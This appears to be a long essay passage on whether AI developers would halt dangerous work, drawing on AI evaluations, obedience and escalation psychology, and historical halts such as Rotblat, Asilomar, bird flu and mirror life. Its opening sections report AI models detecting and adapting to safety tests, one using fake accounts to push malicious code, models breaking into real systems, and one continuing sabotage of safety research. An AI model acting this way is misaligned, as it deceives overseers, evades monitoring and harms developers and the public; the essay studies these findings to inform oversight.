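A test may miss the danger because the model can tell it is a test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses the term "evaluation awareness" for models that recognise an evaluation and behave differently because of it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic examined the internal activity of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and got a figure of about 29 per cent,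 according to *Evaluation Awareness*. The tests and the measures differ, so the two figures don't show a threefold rise.

Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test exposes 80 per cent of the dangerous ones if they don't suspect a test. Safe models always pass. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to about 2. Now suppose that dangerous models suspect a test 96 per cent of the time and always behave well when they do. The test then exposes only about 3 per cent of them, and a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only to 9.7 per cent. All these figures except the 96 per cent are invented, and they describe the worst case, since a model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would.

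Even specialists find it hard to say how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. A model can also mistake a real system for a simulated one. In Anthropic's four incidents, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but the systems it broke into were real.

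Tests still find some harmful behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company, to test whether it sabotages safety research. In a later round, UK AISI found no model that did so unprompted, but in 7 per cent of cases Claude Mythos Preview actively continued sabotage that was already under way. A developer should take a result like that seriously, but evaluation awareness makes clean results hard to interpret.

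Testers are trying to make their simulations more realistic, and companies also watch what models do outside tests. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use and uses auditing agents to look for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). But monitoring may also be getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

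### Thresholds fixed in advance

Developers can decide beforehand which result will make them stop, and stop when they get it, so that they don't have to rely on recognising the danger in the moment. Quinn said the self-torturer should likewise choose a setting in advance and stop there, even though the next step will look as harmless as the last. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices reach a level set in calmer times.

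A threshold does deal with gradual paths if it applies to the total risk. If the developer whose models each carried half a per cent of risk had set a limit of 10 per cent for the whole series, she would stop before the twenty-second model. She would also have less room to redefine danger as she went along. But she has to know the total, and nobody can look up the chance of catastrophe the way a trader looks up a share price. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that when models do well on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has just taught them to game the benchmarks.

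Whoever writes the threshold also has to guess what will go wrong, and to do so early, when people know least, according to Collingridge's argument. If OpenAI had promised to stop once its agents broke into another company, the promise would have taken effect only after the break-in. A promise to stop at any unauthorised traffic would have covered the traffic in May, but it would also have covered a good deal of harmless traffic. Staff who have dealt with many false alarms are likely to dismiss the next one.

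Thresholds also depend on working tests and monitoring, which can fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, highlights an eleven-month gap in the automated screening for chemical and biological misuse, which Anthropic had not noticed at the time. The post also notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate AI research have saturated, meaning models now score too close to the top for the tests to tell them apart.

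Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research because AI that speeds up AI development could produce dangerous systems faster than people can check them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the private version of the report was less certain, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Access to extensive internal data did not settle the question for METR, whose *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the confidential evidence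 as open to several plausible interpretations.

A company can allow for this uncertainty by acting early. Suppose it has promised to halt when the speed-up reaches 2, and its estimates have a standard error of 0.3 (an invented figure). If the errors follow a bell curve, an estimate of 1.97 leaves about a 46 per cent chance that the true figure is already above 2. To keep that chance to 5 per cent, the company would have to halt at an estimate of about 1.5. The developer who ordered the halt would then be stopping work that, on the available evidence, was probably still below the threshold.

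## Whether people do what they say they would do

A developer who sees the danger in time still has to do what she said she would, which may mean losing her job, her shares or ten years of work. Psychologists have studied the gap between what people say they would do and what they actually do since the 1960s, often by asking one group how they would act in a difficult situation and putting another group in it.

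### Predicted and actual disobedience

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) ran one of the closest parallels to the developer's case, testing whether students at the VU University in Amsterdam would help recruit their friends for a harmful experiment. A stern, formally dressed experimenter asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then described an invented study of sensory deprivation that he said he had helped to run in Rome. By his account, all six participants had panicked, some had hallucinated, and he had carried on when two of them asked to stop, because stopping would have spoiled the data. He said he now wanted to repeat the study on students, and asked the student to write an enthusiastic message urging the friends they had named to take part, without mentioning the harmful effects. Then he left the student alone in a room with a mailbox and forms for reporting the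 research anonymously to an ethics committee.

Of the 149 students, 114 wrote the message and did nothing more, 21 refused, and 14 reported the experimenter, nine of whom had also written the message. The researchers also described the situation in detail to another 138 students at the university and asked what they would do and what the average student there would do.

| | Obey | Refuse | Report |
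|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for oneself | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| Predicted for the average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |
| What students did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |

One group predicted what they would do and another faced the request, so we can't tell from the study whether people who expect to resist are more likely to do so than people who don't. About 96 per cent of the first group expected to refuse or report, and 23.5 per cent of the second group did. If the groups were alike, at most about a quarter of those who expected to resist would have done so, even if everyone who resisted would have predicted it. Replacing the invented 0.6 for follow-through with 0.24 in the worked example of the four conditions lowers the chance of preventing the harm from about 0.10 to about 0.04.

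Resisting was fairly easy in this experiment. The students could leave without penalty, they had ten minutes alone to think, and the people at risk were their friends. But they knew that a committee was still deciding whether to allow the study, so some may have assumed someone else would catch the problem. A staff researcher whose company has a safety team can assume the same. Personality tests didn't distinguish those who obeyed from those who refused or reported, although the researchers thought they would need a larger sample to detect differences. The result gives little help to a company that hopes to hire only people who would speak up.

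Stanley Milgram had found a similar gap at Yale half a century earlier. He told volunteers to give a man electric shocks, rising to 450 volts, each time the man made a mistake in a memory test. The man was an actor and received no shocks. Milgram asked 14 psychology students to guess how many people in a hundred would continue to 450 volts, and no guess was higher than three. In the experiment, 26 of 40 did. He later described the procedure to 110 people, including 39 psychiatrists, and all 110 expected to stop before the end.

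The 65 per cent figure may overstate how many people would obey if they believed the shocks were real. An analysis by one of Milgram's assistants, unpublished for decades, found that volunteers who believed this tended to stop earlier than those who suspected a trick. The setting also made a great difference. When two actors posing as volunteers refused to continue, only 4 of 40 people went to the end. A developer may likewise find it much easier to stop after two respected colleagues have stopped, but the first person to stop would have no such example to follow.

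Some newer experiments have found more resistance. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, an experimenter ordered volunteers to give another volunteer real, painful shocks. The task had six versions, with 30 people in each. Between 8 and 24 people per version said they had deliberately disobeyed, for a total of 108 out of 180. Disobeying some orders is less demanding than walking out, but the range shows that there is no single natural rate of obedience. *When the brain says "No!"*, a brain-scanning study, found that people who disobeyed harmful orders more often also gave moral reasons more weight (a correlation of 0.47, where 1 would be a perfect match). Money also seems to matter, as those who cared more about earning extra disobeyed less (−0.44). Participants rated their reasons afterwards, so some may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves.

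Obedience experiments apply mostly to staff researchers, who work under someone else's authority. A chief executive gives the orders, and her prediction that she would stop can be wrong for other reasons.

### Better at predicting others

In *Feeling "holier than thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked Cornell students, with no authority directing them, about a charity's upcoming flower sale. Of these students, 83 per cent said they would buy at least one daffodil, and on average they expected 56 per cent of their fellow students to do so. After the sale, 43 per cent had bought one. In another study, students predicted that they would donate an average of $2.44 of a $5 payment and that others would donate $1.83. Students who actually received the money donated an average of $1.53.

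The students estimated other people's generosity roughly correctly but overestimated their own. An article in The Psychologist summarises the wider finding that people predict their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own. We allow for inconvenience and temptation when predicting what others will do, but rely too much on our good intentions when predicting what we will do ourselves.

An interviewer could therefore ask a developer what most people in her position would do, and give that answer more weight than what she says she would do herself. The answer would still be a weak forecast, because the Amsterdam students were less wrong about the average student than about themselves but still expected only about 19 per cent to obey, when over 76 per cent did.

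### When a stronger intention changes behaviour

Intentions still predict behaviour. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 between the two, across many kinds of behaviour. Squaring that gives 0.28, so differences in intention account for 28 per cent of the variation in what people do, a lot by the standards of psychology. But a correlation can overstate how much intentions affect behaviour. Someone who runs every morning intends to run tomorrow and will probably do so, but habit may explain both the intention and the run.

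Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatment raised intentions by 0.66 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people differ) and behaviour by 0.36. If half of the untreated people did the behaviour, a shift of 0.36 would bring the share among the treated to about 64 per cent. A later meta-analysis of physical activity by Rhodes and Dickau found that a rise of 0.45 in intentions brought a rise of only 0.15 in behaviour.

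People who intend to act often fail to, while people who don't intend to act rarely do. Prestwich (2015) describes how Orbell and Sheeran sorted people by whether they intended to act and whether they did. In Sheeran's 2002 review of such studies, typically 47 per cent of those who intended to act did not, while only 7 per cent of those with no such intention acted anyway. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, likewise estimate that people carry out their intentions about half the time. So if developers are at all like the people in these studies, one who intends to stop is far more likely to stop than one who doesn't, but still has only about an even chance of doing so.

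But most of this research concerns health behaviour such as exercising, taking vitamins and going for cancer screening. People fail to do these things partly because they forget or put them off. A developer who means to stop if her system threatens to kill people is unlikely to forget. She is more likely to carry on because doing so seems justified at the time.

### Escalation of commitment

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a financial officer at a struggling company. Half decided which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for development, and the other half read that someone else had decided. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly, and split another $20 million between the two. Students who had picked the division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other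 three groups each gave the chosen division an average of between $8 million and $10 million.

Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In the usual explanation, a manager makes a decision that others know is hers, then gets bad news about it. Stopping would make the loss certain and force her to admit that she chose badly, but if she invests more, she may still turn out to be right. So she invests more, and when more bad news comes, she has more money to lose and a longer record of confidence to defend.

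Staw measured only how the students divided the money, so the claim that they were trying to justify themselves is an inference. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* lists two rival explanations: people take more risks when they face losses, and whoever made the first choice may simply have preferred that option. It also points out that most experiments on escalation use hypothetical scenarios, and that almost none test the effect of responsibility with real consequences.

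The effect has not replicated reliably. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's scenario to 365 Polish speakers, most of them under 27. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. Staw had also asked the students who made the first decision to justify it briefly in writing. The replication left this step out because Białek and colleagues thought it confused the test. But the step could matter if the wish to justify oneself drives escalation, and an AGI developer may have spent years justifying her project to investors and journalists.

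Other recent tests had mixed results. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used experimental economics methods and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and when they had been responsible for the investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, reports partial support for Staw. Responsibility seems to make people persist sometimes, but not always.

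There is firmer evidence that what people have already spent affects whether they continue. In *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) combined over 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate their commitment more when they have already put in more money and time. Closeness to the end may matter even more than the amount spent. Conlon and Garland (1993) separated the two in a scenario about a research project, and found that willingness to continue depended on how nearly complete the project was, while money already spent explained little more. People building AGI often believe that they are a few years from finishing, which may make them less willing to stop.

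Past investment can affect moral judgement too. In *Wronging past rights*, Meyers, Białek and colleagues (2019) asked participants about actions that were both harmful and futile. Participants were more willing to continue such an action, and found it more acceptable, if somebody had already invested in it. The momentum that Joy saw in the atomic bomb project could be the same effect on a much larger scale.

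One remedy is to have someone else decide whether to continue. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation and found conditional support for making different people responsible for starting a project and for its later stages. For an individual developer, this means that the founder may be the wrong person to judge whether a project should stop, despite being the person who can most easily stop it.

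### How continuing comes to seem right

People in these experiments knew that things were going badly. A developer can also avoid reaching that conclusion through motivated reasoning, the tendency of people to search for and weigh evidence in ways that favour the conclusion they want. This usually has limits, since people want to believe they are being fair and need at least a plausible case.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues demonstrated this bias in 1995. They gave pairs of students the same file on a road accident, in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a cash bonus for accuracy. When the students learned their parts before reading the file, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the drivers'. When they learned their parts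 after reading it, the gap was about $7,000, and far fewer pairs failed to settle. Most of the bias therefore seems to have arisen during the reading, and the bonus did not remove it.

Self-esteem can have a similar effect. *A New Look at Motivated Inference* (Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman, 1995) reports three studies in which people tended to define success in ways that flattered themselves when they were under pressure to maintain their self-esteem, but not otherwise. For instance, people who had to play a therapist became more self-serving in their views of what makes a good therapist.

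Albert Bandura's theory of moral disengagement concerns a different problem, in which people see the harm but stop applying their standards to it. Bandura thought most people behave decently because they would otherwise condemn themselves, but that they can switch off this self-condemnation in several ways. They can tell themselves that the harm serves a higher purpose, call it by a milder name, or compare it with something worse. They can assign responsibility to a superior or spread it across a group. They can also play down the consequences, blame the victims, or think of the victims as less than human.

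In a 1975 experiment by Bandura, Underwood and Fromson, students set stronger shocks when they shared responsibility for the level than when each was individually responsible. They also set stronger shocks after overhearing someone describe the recipients as little better than animals. A good cause can also make people less honest. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* reports that people cheated more when their cheating also raised money for charity at no cost to them, and that the charity had a larger effect than a dishonest partner did.

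Bandura's categories fit remarks that are easy to imagine in an AI company. "We're going to cure cancer" appeals to a higher purpose, "better us than a reckless competitor" compares the work with something worse, and "the board signed off on it" shifts responsibility to the board. But each of these remarks may also be true, and someone who makes it may have weighed the matter honestly. The theory makes it easy to accuse an opponent of rationalising, which she will find hard to disprove. It can also be hard to tell when a justification arose. Some of the Amsterdam students who wrote the message explained that the experimenter had asked them to, or that it was expected of them. These thoughts might have led them to comply, or the students might have come up with them afterwards as an excuse.

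The experiment closest to a company's decision is in Armstrong's *Social Irresponsibility in Management* (1977). It used the case of Panalba, a drug that its manufacturer had kept selling despite evidence that it was killing some patients. Nearly everyone who read about the decision as an outsider called it irresponsible. But when groups of management students and managers played the company's board, none of those acting as an ordinary board withdrew the drug at once, and about four in five chose to keep selling it and fight a ban. Far fewer made that choice when they had instructions to represent everyone the company affected and figures on what each option would do to those people. The participants were role-playing, and real directors might fear prison or remorse. But the participants had no shares in the company, and the role alone was enough to change what they were prepared to do.

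A hypothetical developer leads a team of forty, owns shares that will be worth $20 million if the next model succeeds, and has told the press that her company is the careful one. A test suggests that the model sometimes sabotages safety research. She reasonably asks for a second test, but when it finds no sign of sabotage, she doesn't ask for a third. Her team has worked weekends since spring, and her deputy says that a less careful competitor will release something similar within months. She decides to continue with extra monitoring, without ever concluding that the work has turned harmful.

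Studies of other people have found that financial interest and threats to self-esteem bias judgement, shared responsibility weakens restraint, and past investment often encourages persistence. Nobody has measured these effects together in a developer facing a dangerous model, so it is an inference that they would add up there. The inference seems fair, because shares and status at an AI company are much larger than the rewards that were enough to bias students. But the harm would also be larger, which gives the developer a stronger reason to get the answer right.

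### What preparation can do

A student who takes part in a laboratory study for course credit has about ten minutes to deal with a situation she has never imagined. A developer may have thought about stopping for years, discussed it with friends, and taken legal advice. Her own life may also be at risk, unlike those of the students in Amsterdam. These are good reasons to expect her to do better than the students did, but weaker reasons to be confident that she would. The psychiatrists who wrongly predicted Milgram's results were experts of a kind, and she may know the danger only as a disputed probability, while the loss of her company is certain.

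According to The Psychologist, research in real workplaces by Miceli, Near and colleagues suggests that three circumstances help employees report wrongdoing: convincing evidence, co-workers who don't dismiss their concerns, and a sense that speaking up will have some effect. A new recruit with a bad feeling about some log files may lack all three, which a respected safety researcher with a clear test result has.

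The best-tested way for a person to get herself to follow through is an if-then plan, which psychologists call an implementation intention. She decides that if a particular situation arises, she will do a particular thing, rather than just resolving to do it. The plan is supposed to work because she notices the situation more readily and has already decided what to do. In an early experiment, Gollwitzer and Brandstätter asked students to write a report, within two days of Christmas Eve, on how they spent it. About three-quarters of those who had planned when and where they would write it did so, compared with about a third of the rest.

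Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of planning when, where and how to act, and found an average benefit of 0.65 of a standard deviation. That is nearly twice the change in behaviour that Webb and Sheeran found from strengthening intentions, although the two analyses covered different studies. Benefits can be much smaller outside the laboratory. When Milkman and colleagues prompted employees of a large company to write down the date and time at which they would get a flu vaccination, the share who got one rose from about 33% to 37%.

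*Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, a review of many meta-analyses, puts efforts to increase people's knowledge at the bottom of its ranking of ways to change individuals' behaviour. Just teaching a developer about escalation and moral disengagement may therefore help her less than having her practise what she would do.

People in these studies of if-then plans mostly wanted to do what they had planned, and no powerful person opposed it. A plan also needs a more definite trigger than "if the model becomes dangerous". For example, a researcher could decide that if a model sabotages safety work in any test, she will send the transcript to a named director before she goes home that day. She could have the director's address and a draft message ready. Nobody has tested whether people would follow such a plan if a manager asked them to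 wait until Monday. But it would give her something definite to do while the evidence was fresh, and a colleague who knew of the plan could later ask whether she had done it.

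## Scientists who stopped and scientists who went on

No experiment has asked people to give up their life's work, but in a few historical cases scientists have had to decide whether to abandon research that they, or people they respected, thought dangerous. Almost everyone on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, carried on. On three later occasions, biologists agreed to stop together.

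### Why Rotblat joined

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who moved to Liverpool in 1939 to work with James Chadwick, the discoverer of the neutron. His wife was too ill to travel, and the German invasion trapped her in Poland. Rotblat had realised that splitting uranium atoms might produce an enormous explosion, and at first he tried to put the idea out of his mind. Then, according to *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (Miller, 2005), he convinced himself that the only way to stop Germany from using such a bomb was to have one too and threaten to retaliate. He never meant anyone to use it, even against Germany.

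Fear of Hitler brought in others. The young physicist Richard Feynman wanted to turn the work down to finish his thesis. According to OSTI's *Richard Feynman*, he went back to the thesis for about three minutes, then began to pace, frightened that Germany would get the bomb first.

Rotblat joined because Germany might be building a bomb, so if it wasn't, he should stop. This condition was much clearer than Joy's because it depended on a fact about Germany, not on how uneasy Rotblat felt.

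He reached Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico, early in 1944. He described his time there in a 1985 article, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, reprinted in part in *Rotblat Account*. In March, over dinner at the Chadwicks' house, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat felt that this aim betrayed an ally, since thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting Germany. He also talked with the physicist Niels Bohr, who feared a nuclear arms race between East and West. But he stayed until late 1944. By then, according to The New York Review of Books, an American intelligence mission called Alsos had reached Strasbourg and found evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project. Chadwick passed on the news, and Rotblat asked to leave.

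He had suspected as much for months. In a 1998 interview he said he realised Germany was unlikely to match the American effort as soon as he arrived and saw how vast it was. He kept working because he couldn't be sure that the Germans hadn't found a shortcut. In fact they had practically abandoned their project as early as 1942, as he later wrote in Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash*. So even a man with an unusually clear reason to stop learned that it applied about two years late, and until then a small doubt kept him working.

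### What leaving cost, and what it changed

When Rotblat asked to leave Los Alamos, its head of intelligence produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented, but he had broken a security rule by meeting a friend in Santa Fe, which made him vulnerable. The security officers threatened to arrest him if he told his colleagues why he was leaving. He agreed to say instead that he was worried about his wife, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The spying accusation kept him out of the United States until 1964, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. He moved into medical physics, campaigned against nuclear weapons for the rest of his life, and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

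His departure had no visible effect on the bomb. The narrator of the documentary *Day After Trinity* says the scientists at Los Alamos began working six-day weeks shortly after American intelligence learned of the German failure. The physicist Frank Oppenheimer, brother of the laboratory's director, Robert, recalled that "nobody slowed up one little bit" after Germany surrendered in May 1945. Robert Wilson, whose group Rotblat had worked in, said he would like to think he would have walked away at that point, and couldn't understand why he hadn't. He knew of nobody who had left or even suggested it. Rotblat's colleagues heard only that he was anxious about his wife, so they had no example to follow, unlike the volunteers in Milgram's experiments who saw two others refuse.

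Rotblat said the most common reason the others stayed was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. He thought these groups together were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let someone else decide how to use their work. In an interview for Web of Stories, a colleague of Feynman's recalls Feynman saying that those on the project were so caught up in its technical wonder that they hardly noticed their original reason for it had gone.

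At least one group discussed stopping. Wilson held a meeting on "the impact of the gadget on civilization", which Robert Oppenheimer tried to talk him out of. Between 30 and 50 people came, including Oppenheimer. He argued that the bomb should not remain a military secret and that the world should know about it while setting up the United Nations. The attendees were convinced, and everyone went back to working as hard as they could.

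Oppenheimer's argument had some merit, because the war with Japan was still going on. Escalation of commitment may well have played a part too, and Rotblat largely blamed inertia. The scientists had lost their first reason for building the bomb and found others that seemed good enough. A developer who joined an AI company to keep a reckless competitor from building AGI first could likewise find new reasons to continue if the competitor dropped out.

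Scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence how the government would use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee under James Franck urged the government not to attack civilians and called for international control of nuclear energy. Leo Szilard followed with a petition. The government heeded neither, and in August it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

### What historians have questioned

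Rotblat's story is more complicated than later retellings suggest. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports the findings of Andrew Brown, Rotblat's biographer. The story does not seem to have been public before Rotblat's 1985 article, in which he warned that he had left out "extraneous personal elements" and that they were not unimportant. Brown argues that Chadwick had his own reasons for wanting Rotblat gone. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists on the project who wanted to return to France, where their former boss was a known Communist. Chadwick could simplify matters by removing all non-British members of his delegation, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. On this account, Rotblat was pushed out at least as much as he chose to leave. Brown adds that for some years after the war Rotblat continued to teach nuclear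 physics to people he knew would join the British atomic programme.

Historians have also questioned the dinner with Groves. Stan Norris, Groves's biographer, points out in a comment on Wellerstein's post that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after it, so the news about Germany better explains his departure. Rotblat told The New York Review of Books much the same. The remark is plausible, since Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge. Other details are harder to accept. Rotblat wrote that a box holding all his documents vanished on the train to New York, yet his archive contains many of his papers from Los Alamos. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) discusses how such contradictions could have arisen.

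Rotblat's convictions were plainly deep, as Wellerstein says. But if Chadwick was glad to see him go, Rotblat may have found it easier to leave than an American colleague would have. In that case, the best-known example of a scientist who stopped is weaker evidence that conscience can overcome pressure. Many developers readily promise to stop, but Rotblat wouldn't make such a promise even after leaving the bomb project and thinking about it for forty years. In 1985 he asked whether people had learned enough to avoid repeating the mistake, and wrote of himself, "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way".

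### Recombinant DNA

The biologists who halted work on recombinant DNA had an advantage over Rotblat because they could talk to one another. Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the summer of 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg lectured in Sicily on joining DNA from a monkey tumour virus to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Berg recalls in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that about eighty people stayed up until midnight, drinking beer and arguing about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. One fear was that altered bacteria might escape and carry cancer-causing genes into people.

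In 1973 the participants at a conference on nucleic acids decided to take their concerns to the public. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the letter that a committee under Berg published in July 1974, asking scientists everywhere to hold off voluntarily from two types of experiment. One type gave bacteria a resistance gene that their species did not already have. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The committee asked only that experiments with other animal DNA not be undertaken lightly. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose work had made gene cloning practical, also signed the letter.

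Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do next. According to *Trust in Science*, the conference refined the ban and lifted part of it. Most of the work could go ahead with precautions matched to its estimated danger. The halt had therefore delayed certain experiments by about seven months for the people who joined it, and they could do other research in the meantime.

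The epidemics they feared never came. The halt may have prevented one, or the experiments may have been safe all along, so Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can stop together, but it doesn't establish that stopping averted a disaster. Cobb (2025) argues in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that the meeting lacked insight into deliberate misuse because Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was absent.

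### Bird flu

In the flu case, most of the alarm came from outside the laboratories. Teams under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so it could spread between ferrets through coughs and sneezes. Flu researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people, and critics warned that an escaped virus might start a deadly pandemic, according to WGBH's *Scientists Put An End To Moratorium On Bird Flu Research* (2013). In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, but the pause lasted just over a year.

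According to Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2013) in *Transmission studies resume for avian flu*, the researchers paused their work so that they had time to explain its benefits and describe their safety measures, and so that governments and organisations could review their policies. The researchers did not set out to discover whether they should give up the work. When the pause ended, Kawaoka said, "The greater risk is not doing research", according to Live Science's *Controversial Bird Flu Research to Resume*. He and Fouchier had already made their viruses before the pause.

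Still, the pause held until the researchers ended it, and they did so with a condition. MDedge's *H5N1 flu researchers lift self-imposed moratorium* reports that the 40 researchers endorsed new experiments only in countries with established rules for them, which did not yet include the United States. Kawaoka's laboratory therefore had to wait. A developer who says she would stop may mean that she would pause as these researchers did, while governments wrote rules for work she still believed in. Such a pause can be useful, but being willing to pause doesn't show what she would do if the rules required her to give up the work for good.

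### Mirror life

The refusal to build mirror life goes further. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one of them. Its proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so many of their defences might fail against it. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, describes a 300-page technical report which warned that such organisms could spread across the world, fatally infect humans and drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction.

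In December 2024, 38 researchers published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) in *Science*, with an accompanying report. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms. Two of them later explained in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working toward the technology they were now warning against. Those researchers gave up their own goal without an accident or public outcry to force them. They also avoided Collingridge's dilemma, because they could work out from existing biology what might go wrong before there was an industry to dismantle.

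By late 2026 the refusal had not become a settled ban. Glickstein (2026) writes in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that mirror life does not exist, that scientists might be able to create it in the next 10 to 30 years, and that policy discussions are still taking shape. Cara (2026) reports in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* that some scientists are pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. Ireland (2026) writes in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that almost everyone agrees with the title, but that preventing mirror life is proving harder than one might think. One difficulty is deciding which research to restrict, because individual mirror molecules could lead to better medicines, but a laboratory that learns to make more of them also gets closer to a mirror cell.

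The biologists' refusal has inspired a pledge for AI researchers, but the biologists have given up little so far, because nobody could build a mirror bacterium this year even if they tried. They will face a harder test if a laboratory is one step from building one and has a paying customer.

### What the halts had in common

All three halts involved few people. Forty researchers could end the flu pause, and the mirror life paper had 38 authors, including several of the people best placed to build it. Similarly, only a handful of companies lead AGI development. But a chief executive can't commit her company to stopping as easily as a professor can put aside an experiment, because investors, customers and thousands of employees depend on the work continuing.

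The biologists also drew fairly clear boundaries. A scientist in 1974 knew before starting an experiment whether it would link genes from an animal virus to a plasmid. An AI developer who promises not to build a model that can escape human control may not know, even after testing a model, whether it can. Developers could agree on a boundary they can check beforehand, such as a limit on the computing power used in training, but it would forbid some harmless models and permit some dangerous ones, particularly as training methods improve.

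Little money was at stake for the biologists. Gene cloning had no industry behind it in 1974 (Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech only in 1976), and nobody sells mirror bacteria. Anthropic's computing agreements, by contrast, may be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The biologists could also stop one kind of experiment and keep their laboratories, salaries and reputations, whereas a company that exists to build AGI would be stopping most of what it does.

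Peers and funders supported each halt too. Collins and Fauci, who headed the US National Institutes of Health and its infectious disease institute, publicly applauded the flu researchers for their pause. A scientist considering a halt has less to fear when the people who award grants approve of it. AI companies, however, get their money mainly from investors and customers, who are paying for more capable systems. Peer support for stopping may be growing in AI, now that several company heads favour agreed limits.

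Three successes can't show which of these features mattered, because failed attempts might have had them too. The Manhattan Project had some of them and still carried on. It was a single project with one funder and no shareholders, and Germany's failure gave those who had joined because of Hitler an obvious point at which to stop. But it lacked a funder who wanted to stop and scientists who were free to tell each other why they might. One wartime project is weak evidence, but it suggests that a developer's willingness to stop will be a stronger safeguard if her funders share it and she can explain her reasons to her colleagues.

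### The refusers nobody remembers

We can't tell from these cases how often scientists stop. Rotblat is famous because he left the most famous scientific project of the century and later won a Nobel Prize. If he had died in 1984, he might be remembered as having gone home because he was worried about his wife. Others refused to join, including Max Born and Lise Meitner, according to Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb*. A reader's comment on *Remembering Joseph Rotblat*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the physicist Franco Rasetti. Scientists who quietly dropped a dangerous idea before there was any project to leave are even harder to find.

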